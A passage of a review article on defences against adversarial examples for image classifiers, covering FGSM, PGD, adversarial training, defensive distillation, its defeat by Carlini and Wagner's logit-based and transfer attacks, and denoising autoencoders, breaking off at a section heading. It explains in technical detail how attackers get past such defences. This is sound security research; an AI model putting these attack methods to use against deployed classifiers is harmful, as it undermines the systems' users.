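# Denoising and knowledge distillation as combined defences against adversarial examples

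## Adversarial examples, distillation and denoising: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates modern work on adversarial examples for neural networks to 2013, when two research groups independently showed how to find them using gradients. Dozens of defences followed, but many failed as soon as someone attacked them carefully.

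A denoiser is a network or procedure that cleans an input before the classifier receives it. Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers originally developed the denoising networks described below to learn useful features, and distillation to shrink large models. Since the mid-2010s, people have tried both as defences against adversarial examples, first separately and then together.

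### What a classifier computes

An image enters a neural network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns them into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training uses a measure of error, the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for the image and $y$ for the correct label. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which, when there is a single correct label, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. This loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training computes the gradient of the loss, meaning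 how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker can use the same machinery, but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image so that the loss goes up. Some limit has to apply, or the attacker could simply paste in a picture of something else. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the common definition: $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if the classifier gets $x'$ wrong and the distance between the two is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. For images the distance is often the maximum norm,

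$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

which means that no single pixel value may move by more than $\epsilon$. A typical budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image. Other work bounds the Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length of the whole change.

The norm is a stand-in for human judgement. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, instead use human judgement in the definition itself, requiring that a human annotator give both images the same label while the classifier does not. This definition is closer to what people care about but much harder to compute. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect a norm bound, but they defend the bound by arguing that a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

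Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain how such a small change can have so large an effect. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, then moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $n = 3{,}072$. Suppose that $m = 0.02$, $\epsilon = 8/255$, and the score is the correct class's lead over its only rival. If the lead starts at 1.5, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 82%. The attack lowers the score by $0.0314 \times 0.02 \times 3{,}072 \approx 1.93$, which turns the lead into a deficit of 0.43 and reduces the probability to 39%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only about 0.03 if the weights are all about equally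 large.

### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

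On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the images attacked in this way at $\epsilon = 0.25$, and its average confidence in the answers was 97.6%. Although this is a large change, people can still read the digits because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white. On a photograph, a change no larger than the smallest step of an 8-bit image changed the label given by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

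A single step can overshoot or miss when the loss surface bends. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore made projected gradient descent (PGD) their standard attack. It takes many small steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

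Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For the maximum norm, the projection clips each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. The attack usually starts at a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that attacks relying on gradients alone would rarely do much better, though the argument is empirical and they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

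The same paper gives the standard formula for adversarial training, which is the practice of training a classifier on adversarial examples made against it as it learns:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples it produces. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained this way using FGSM as the attack, which cut their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to them and has no robustness to PGD. Training on PGD examples instead improved robustness modestly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their PGD-trained network had 45.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Its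 accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

They also give an example of how a weak test can mislead. An earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.7, but an attacker who may change each pixel's value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label.

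### What the attacker knows

A security claim has to specify what the attacker knows as well as the budget, which limits what the attacker may do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner distinguish attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of a defence. In an oblivious attack, the attacker doesn't know the defence exists and computes adversarial examples on the undefended classifier. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target's gradients, so they attack a substitute model and rely on the fact that the same adversarial example often fools several networks. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights, and their attack is adaptive if they design it against the whole defended system.

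Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write the defended system as $f(g(x))$, where $f$ is the classifier and $g$ is a preprocessor, such as a denoiser, whose output is close to its input. An oblivious attacker follows the gradient of $f$, while an adaptive one follows the gradient of $f(g(x))$, which is often enough to defeat the defence when $g$ is smooth. Papers do not always use the labels this way. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, report "white-box" results for attacks on the classifier without its denoiser, and acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word.

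The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under attack depended heavily on what the attacker knew. It was 86.0% against adversarial examples made with seven steps of PGD on a copy with ordinary training, 64.2% when the copy had gone through the same adversarial training as the network, and 50.0% when the attacker used the network itself. The defence was the same each time, so testing only the weakest attack would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

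Liao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are less likely in practice, and that defences against black-box attacks are therefore more desirable. This fairly describes many deployed systems, and NIST likewise calls black-box attacks the most practical, but it does not justify testing a defence only against black-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but cannot count on hiding the method. Robustness to a fully informed attacker also implies robustness to less informed ones, but the reverse does not hold. Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

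Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker but leaves adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. FGSM and PGD then fail and the defence looks robust, but an attacker who finds these examples another way can still break it.

NIST asks for tests against strong adaptive attacks for reasons like this. The defences it considers most promising are adversarial training, formal verification and certified methods such as randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input. Its list does not include distillation or input cleaning in their own right. Progress has been slow. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes even robustness to small perturbations as an unsolved "toy" problem, and partly blames evaluations that lacked rigour for the slow progress.

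### Knowledge distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress a large network, or a group of them, into one small enough to deploy. They noticed that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers carry information that the plain label lacks. For example, one handwritten 2 may get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the reverse is true.

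Probabilities that small barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities at $T = 1$ are 99.3%, 0.7% and less than 0.01%. At $T = 5$ they are 67%, 24% and 9%. These softer probabilities from the teacher, the soft targets, become the student's training labels. Where the correct labels are available too, the student minimises a weighted sum:

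$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\, T^2\, H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + \lambda\, H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, $p$ the teacher's probabilities and $q$ the student's. The weight $\lambda$ on the correct labels is usually small. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from the soft targets, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would change the relative weight of the two terms. After training, the student runs at $T = 1$.

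On the MNIST test set, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at $T = 20$. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

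Their result for large $T$ is relevant to denoisers. Let $v_i$ be the teacher's logits and $z_i$ the student's, with each set having mean zero. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, the gradient of the soft-target loss with respect to $z_i$ approaches $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$. In this limit, distillation is equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the two sets of logits.

Distillation was not designed for security. Papernot and colleagues adapted it as a defence later the same year, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), but stronger attacks soon defeated that defence.

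### The denoising autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses or re-encodes its input and then tries to rebuild it. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, changed one thing: they damaged the input first and asked for the undamaged original back. The steps are

$$x \;\to\; \tilde{x} \;\to\; h = s(W\tilde{x} + b) \;\to\; \hat{x} = s(W'h + b')$$

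The first arrow represents the corruption. Vincent and colleagues set a fixed share of randomly chosen pixel values to zero. The encoder maps the damaged image $\tilde{x}$ to a hidden code $h$, and the decoder maps the code to a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The function $s$ squashes each value into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises a reconstruction loss between $\hat{x}$ and the clean $x$, commonly the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, though they used a form of cross-entropy. Copying the input to the output no longer solves the task, so the network has to learn which pixel values tend to occur together.

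Vincent and colleagues picture natural images as lying on a thin, curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values. Corruption pushes an image off this surface, and the autoencoder learns to push it back. They used this method only to find good starting weights for deep classifiers, and they corrupted images only during training. It might also suggest a defence, if adversarial examples lie just off the surface, but their corruption was random, whereas an attacker picks the worst direction available. Goodfellow and colleagues later measured how much this difference matters for classifiers. A network they trained on images with random noise of size $\epsilon$ still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

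### Three ways of joining them

The simplest combination uses a denoiser to clean the training data for a distilled classifier. Badjie, Cecílio and Casimiro (2023), in *Denoising Autoencoder-based Defensive Distillation as an Adversarial Robustness Algorithm*, trained an autoencoder on clean and attacked images of German traffic signs. It reconstructs the training images and discards those it cannot restore. A teacher then learns from the remaining images at a temperature of $T = 5$, and its soft labels train the student. They focused mainly on poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training set, but also tested the student on adversarial inputs made with FGSM and its iterative form. The denoiser and classifier remain separate, and the denoiser's loss does not include the effect of its output on classification.

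Liao and colleagues tied the two together by making the classifier the denoiser's teacher. They had found that a denoiser trained to match pixels leaves a small residue of the perturbation, which the classifier amplifies layer by layer until the label is wrong again. So they compared the classifier's internal responses to the clean image $x$ and the denoised image $\hat{x}$:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|$$

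where $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$. If $l$ is the layer of logits, this is very nearly the high-temperature case of distillation, with absolute instead of squared differences. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and only the denoiser in front of it learns. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, used a relative of this loss on images with added Gaussian noise. Their denoiser learns to make the classifier give the noisy image the label that it gives the clean one, and the purpose is a provable guarantee.

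A denoiser can also be distilled from another denoiser. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise in many small steps, and they work well as purifiers but are slow. In *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024) train a student to jump from any point on the teacher's denoising path straight to its clean end, so that one evaluation of the network replaces the whole sequence. Their purifier takes about 0.1 seconds per image. *DBLP* (2025) follows a similar plan. "Distillation" has a different meaning in this work, because the student learns a way of cleaning images from the teacher, without soft class probabilities or a temperature. The immediate gain is speed, which is not evidence of robustness, but it may make the defence easier to test properly. Athalye and colleagues observed that defences which run a network repeatedly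 can produce vanishing or exploding gradients, and an attacker faces far less of this problem with a single-step purifier.

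## Defensive distillation and its defeat, 2015 to 2017

Hinton and colleagues had used distillation to make a network smaller. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot and colleagues kept the student the same size as the teacher and hoped that it would be harder to fool. Their procedure, which they called defensive distillation, has four steps:

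1. Train a teacher on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as new labels.
3. Train a student with the same architecture on these soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the student.

The only extra work in defensive distillation is training a second network. The defender doesn't have to generate adversarial examples, and the deployed network runs as fast as before.

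### Why it was supposed to work

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to discourage overconfidence. A badly written 7 may look much like a 1, but the ordinary label assigns a probability of 1 to "7" and 0 to everything else. A teacher network might instead assign 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1". A student trained on those probabilities fits the individual image less tightly, and should therefore classify nearby images more reliably.

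They also argued that a high temperature makes a network less sensitive to its input. If $q_i$ is the probability of class $i$ at temperature $T$ and $x_j$ is one pixel value, their formula for the sensitivity can be rearranged as

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{q_i}{T}\Big(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l q_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\Big)$$

They reasoned that for fixed logits, a higher $T$ makes the network's output less sensitive to its input. The student learns its weights at high $T$ and keeps them when the temperature returns to 1, so it should stay insensitive. They called this an intuition and said that it needed further formal analysis. They also noted that the student's loss is lowest when it reproduces the teacher exactly, so perfect training would give back the teacher. Any advantage of the student over the teacher must therefore come from imperfect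 training.

### The original results

The test used an attack that Papernot and colleagues had developed themselves, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It estimates how much each pixel influences each class, then changes the most useful pixels by a large amount, a few at a time, until the network outputs a wrong class chosen in advance. It gave up after changing 112 input values, out of 784 in an MNIST image. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset and tried all nine wrong classes for each image. The attack's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose:

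| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Two further measurements seemed to confirm that the student was smoother. The first was the average size of the gradient, which was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at $T = 100$. Papernot and colleagues summarised this as a reduction in gradients by factors of up to $10^{30}$. The second was the average share of input values that JSMA had to change, which rose from 1.55% to 13.79% on MNIST at $T = 20$, an increase of 790%. The increase on CIFAR-10 was 556%.

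Both measurements look weaker on inspection. The experiments used 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the smallest number this format holds at full precision is about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. A gradient below $10^{-40}$ is therefore more likely to reflect numerical problems than a very smooth network. JSMA's limit of 112 changed values is 14.3% of an MNIST image. If that limit applied in this experiment too, the 13.79% average was close to the maximum and mostly reflected how often the attack reached its limit. It would then be a poor measure of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

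Papernot and colleagues warned that other attacks, including FGSM, might still work. But they claimed that defensive distillation would not start an arms race. They argued that existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any model, and that it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowing about the defence. In their tests they ran JSMA with full access to the student, but did not adapt the attack to it.

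### Why the gradient vanishes

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) shows how an attacker could exploit the defence. Its explanation starts from the last step of the procedure, where the temperature drops from $T$ to 1.

Most gradient attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) gives it in a convenient form:

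$$\nabla_x L = (q_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} q_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The logits' own gradients can be as large as they like, but each is multiplied by an error term: $q_y - 1$ for the correct class and $q_i$ for each of the others. If the network is completely certain, all the error terms are zero.

Suppose that a student has learned at $T = 20$ and that there is only one rival class. On some image, the two logits differ by 5 after division by the temperature. The softmax then gives the correct class a probability of

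$$q_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5}} = 0.9933$$

and the error term is about 0.007 in size. This is small but perfectly usable. However, for the scaled logits to differ by 5, the raw logits must differ by 100. After deployment, the student no longer divides by 20, so the softmax receives the full gap:

$$q_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-100}} \approx 1 - 3.7 \times 10^{-44}$$

Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. The computer therefore stores the probability as exactly 1, and $q_y - 1$ becomes exactly 0. A gap of about 17 would have been enough. The rival's probability, $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$, is below the normal range of the format, and many processors round such numbers to zero too. FGSM moves each pixel by the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the image does not change.

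An attacker who divides the logits by 20 before applying the softmax restores the gap of 5 and the error term of 0.007. The division takes almost no computation and leaves the student unchanged. Lowering the temperature in step 4 cannot remove any adversarial examples, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest. The student therefore gives every image the same label at $T = 1$ as at $T = 20$.

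Papernot and colleagues' smoothing argument holds only when the logits are not large compared with $T$. For two classes, the softmax contributes a factor of $q_y(1 - q_y)/T$ to the output's sensitivity to the input. With the logits fixed 100 apart, this factor is about $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$ at $T = 1$ and $3.3 \times 10^{-4}$ at $T = 20$, so raising the temperature makes the output about $10^{40}$ times more sensitive. Training at a high temperature makes the logits large, because the network can only match its targets by scaling them up to compensate for the division by $T$. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$.

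An attacker does not need to know which temperature the defender used. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace the rounding error to the gap between the two largest logits, whatever caused that gap. They propose rescaling the logits for each image so that the gap takes a suitable value.

### Repairing the old attack

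The defence's original evaluation ran JSMA on the softmax probabilities, where the gradients had vanished. JSMA usually runs on the logits, which avoids this problem, but Carlini and Wagner explain that this version would also have failed because it gives equal weight to changes in every logit. If a very unlikely class's logit rises from −100 to −90, its probability is still practically zero, yet JSMA gives this change the same weight as an equal change in the leading class's logit. Distillation multiplies these irrelevant changes by about $T$, and the attack then rejects pixels that would have helped it.

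Carlini and Wagner went back to the probabilities, but computed them as $\hat{q} = \operatorname{softmax}(z/T)$. They also simplified the rule for choosing a pixel. If $t$ is the class that the attacker wants, their attack changes the pixel

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \left( 2\,\frac{\partial \hat{q}_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat{q}_j}{\partial x_p} \right)$$

Since the probabilities always add up to 1, the sum on the right is zero. The rule therefore picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

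The modified attack made an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$, the strongest setting in the original paper, predict the chosen wrong class 96.4% of the time. The unmodified attack succeeded 0.45% of the time. The modified attack changed 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. Carlini and Wagner also ran it on an ordinary network, where it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation made the network safer.

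In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.3$, distillation at $T = 100$ reduced the attack's success rate from 88.03% to less than 1.5%. This is weak evidence of robustness, since FGSM relies on the gradient that rounds to zero. But rounding cannot be the full explanation, because the distilled network still resisted FGSM when Carlini and Wagner later divided the logits by $T$. They could not explain why. This resistance makes little difference to the security of the defence, because an attacker can use a stronger attack than FGSM.

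### An attack on the logits

Carlini and Wagner soon had something better. Their second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduces attacks that bypass the softmax altogether. They look for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces the target class $t$, by solving

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta) \quad \text{with } x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

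$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The function $f$ measures how far the target's logit is below the highest other logit. With $\kappa = 0$, it reaches zero when the two are equal, and after that the search only reduces the size of the change. A larger $\kappa$ requires the target's logit to exceed the others by a margin. In the example above, $f$ would start at 100, and its gradient would be the difference between the gradients of two logits, with no exponentials that could round to zero.

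The constant $c$ sets the weight of success relative to distance in the attack's objective. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest value that works. They compared seven candidates for $f$ and judged cross-entropy, the one most often suggested in earlier work, to be the worst. The average gradient of a loss based on probabilities was about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image but $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large near the adversarial example. The standard attacks had this weakness even on ordinary networks, and distillation made it much worse.

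They built a version for each of three ways of measuring the change:

- For the Euclidean norm, they replace each pixel value by $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and search over $w$. This keeps every value between 0 and 1 without any clipping. They start the search from several random points near the image.
- The number of changed pixels (the $\ell_0$ norm) has no useful gradient. The attack runs the Euclidean version, freezes the pixel that contributed least to the result, and repeats until it can no longer succeed with the pixels that are left.
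- The maximum norm only registers the single largest change, so a direct search keeps shifting the excess back and forth between pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fit under it.

All three succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation. The distilled networks used $T = 100$, and the target was a random wrong class. The average size of the change was:

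| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean norm | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Maximum norm | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That seems right for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, distillation may have moved the adversarial examples slightly further from the originals, since two of the three distances grew by about 80%. But the examples were still too close for this to offer protection, because the distance under the maximum norm grew only to 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the usual budget of 8/255.

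They also repeated the original temperature experiment on MNIST, with networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the average distance to the adversarial examples found by the Euclidean attack was unrelated to the temperature, with a correlation of −0.05.

### Attacks that avoid the student's gradient

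A transfer attack uses another network's gradient instead of the student's to construct adversarial examples. Examples that fool the first network by a wider margin $\kappa$ transfer more often. Carlini and Wagner first tested this on two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, and almost all the examples transferred once $\kappa$ reached about 20. Transfer was somewhat harder when they replaced the second network with a distilled one. They needed $\kappa = 40$, but every example then transferred.

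In that experiment the attacker had training data similar to the defender's. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which Papernot wrote with McDaniel, Goodfellow and others, shows that an attacker needs much less data. The attacker sends a small set of images to the target network, sees only the labels it returns, and trains a substitute network on the labelled images. The attacker then repeatedly creates new images by shifting existing ones in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, gets labels for them from the target, and retrains the substitute. Finally, the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target.

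The paper tests this on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when run directly on these networks, but adversarial examples crafted on the substitute fooled them at every temperature. The paper suggests that distillation shrinks the gradients around the training images, while the undistilled substitute still has gradients the attack can use. The defence's inventors were therefore among the first to describe it as gradient masking. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes more generally that a transfer attack can evade any defence that interferes with the attacker's methods without correcting the model's errors.

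*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. The attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise. It then takes small random steps towards the original image, keeping only those after which the network is still wrong. It uses only the final label, so it works even when the probabilities are saturated. It needed about 1.2 million queries to fool ResNet-50, a large photograph classifier, compared with 16,000 forward and as many backward passes for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

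Brendel and colleagues report that FGSM fails on distilled networks, but that the Boundary Attack finds adversarial examples at distances fairly similar to those for ordinary networks. With distillation, the median squared distance rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ on CIFAR-10. Taking square roots gives increases in distance of 8% and about 50%. Carlini and Wagner's results show a similar pattern, with hardly any gain on MNIST and a modest one on CIFAR-10. The two attacks have little in common, so the modest gain may well be real, although it could also reflect chance differences between individual networks.

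### The extended version

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accept that the original defence has failed. They list two ways to evade it: transferring adversarial examples from an undefended substitute model, and using optimisation attacks like Carlini and Wagner's. They attribute the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking, and write that the defence destroys the gradients that FGSM and JSMA need "instead of reducing the model's error".

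Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, for both networks, which removes the cause of the saturation. It also changes what the student learns from the teacher. The teacher processes each training image 20 times with dropout, meaning that a random selection of its neurons is switched off each time. If the logits vary a lot between runs, the teacher is uncertain about the image. Papernot and McDaniel call this variance $\sigma(x)$. The student has an additional outlier class, and its training label for an image divides the probability between the correct class and the outlier class:

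$$k_{\text{correct}} = 1 - \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\max_{x'} \sigma(x')}, \qquad k_{\text{outlier}} = \alpha\,\frac{\sigma(x)}{\max_{x'} \sigma(x')}$$

They set $\alpha = 0.9$, so the image the teacher is least certain about gets 0.1 for its correct class and 0.9 for "outlier". An image that the teacher classifies the same way every time gets close to 1 for its correct class. They assume that adversarial examples lie far from the training data, where the student should have learned to predict "outlier". This might not catch very small perturbations, so they add a loss term that depends on the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one. Little of the original distillation is left, since the teacher now contributes only one number per image and its probabilities for the other classes are not used.

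Papernot and McDaniel tested their new version of defensive distillation only on MNIST. The student network classified 97.28% of clean images correctly, compared with 98.41% for the same architecture without the defence, and labelled fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. On the undefended network, FGSM succeeded 90.8% of the time, JSMA 92.2%, and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's 96.0%. The student corrected or flagged a large fraction of the FGSM and JSMA examples whose perturbations had a Euclidean norm below 4. The optimisation attack still succeeded within a range of confidence settings, which Papernot and McDaniel call an evasion window.

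Papernot and McDaniel also made adversarial examples on substitute models, some defended and some not. These examples fooled the student about as often as direct attacks did. Against the original defence, substitute attacks had worked far better than direct ones, so the similar rates are a reasonable sign that there is less masking. The evidence is otherwise thin. The new defence succeeds most clearly against FGSM and JSMA, which the original had also stopped, and it remains weak against the type of attack that broke the original. Papernot and McDaniel describe their evaluation as preliminary.

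### The same effect without a teacher

The original paper had credited the defence's success to the information in the teacher's probabilities. To support this, Papernot and colleagues trained a control network on labels softened by a fixed rule, which gave the correct class 0.9 and each of the others a small equal share. JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time against this network, and less than about 1% of the time against the distilled one. But they do not specify the temperature at which they trained the control. If it was the usual 1, the difference in temperature could explain the results just as well.

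A much later experiment supports that reading. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained networks at various temperatures on ordinary labels, with no teacher, and attacked them at a temperature of 1 with perturbations of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained at a temperature of 1 had 0% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture trained at 100 had 94.29%, almost as high as its accuracy on clean images. Most of the increase came between temperatures of 10 and 30, as accuracy under attack rose from 0.56% to 91.09%. A jump this sudden looks more like the result of a limit of the number format than of a network gradually becoming smoother.

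Xuan and colleagues interpret the result as robustness, and argue that attacking at a temperature of 1 does not weaken the gradients. The calculation above shows why it does weaken them in networks trained at a high temperature. Their own test with a Carlini and Wagner attack also suggests this, since it reduced the accuracy of the network trained at a temperature of 100 to 37.32%. Even that figure probably overstates the network's robustness, because the version of the attack they used was not particularly strong. It left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD had reduced it to zero.

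*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, treats defensive distillation as insufficient by itself and recommends combining it with adversarial training or a detector. Papernot and McDaniel had already suggested adding adversarial training in 2017, and later researchers did so by distilling from adversarially trained teachers.

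## Denoisers trained on the classifier's own outputs, 2014 to 2018

Researchers were cleaning attacked images about a year before defensive distillation appeared. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, worked with four small MNIST classifiers that each misclassified at most 2% of ordinary test images. They looked for the smallest perturbations that would fool each network, and these raised its error rate to between 99.6% and 100%.

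Gu and Rigazio then trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial examples back into the original images and to leave clean images unchanged. With the autoencoder in front of the classifier, the error rate on adversarial examples fell to between 2.2% and 2.7%. An autoencoder trained on attacks on one classifier also protected the other three, with error rates of 2.2% to 9.2%. Even an ordinary denoising autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise reduced the error rate to between 4.9% and 11.5%. They concluded that adversarial noise has a simple structure and is easy to remove.

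But an autoencoder followed by a classifier is just a longer neural network, so they attacked the two together. This was easier than attacking the classifier alone, so the autoencoder made the system more vulnerable to anyone who knew about it. The average distortion, a measure based on the squared changes in pixel values, was between 0.084 and 0.098 for the bare classifiers and between 0.038 and 0.051 with the autoencoders in place. For the convolutional network, it fell by 60%.

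Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder had blind spots because it had learned nothing about the classification task. They recommended training the complete system together. For their own defence, they dropped the autoencoder and penalised each layer of the classifier for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. Attackers then needed 8% to 27% more distortion, but still succeeded every time.

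### Why matching pixels is not enough

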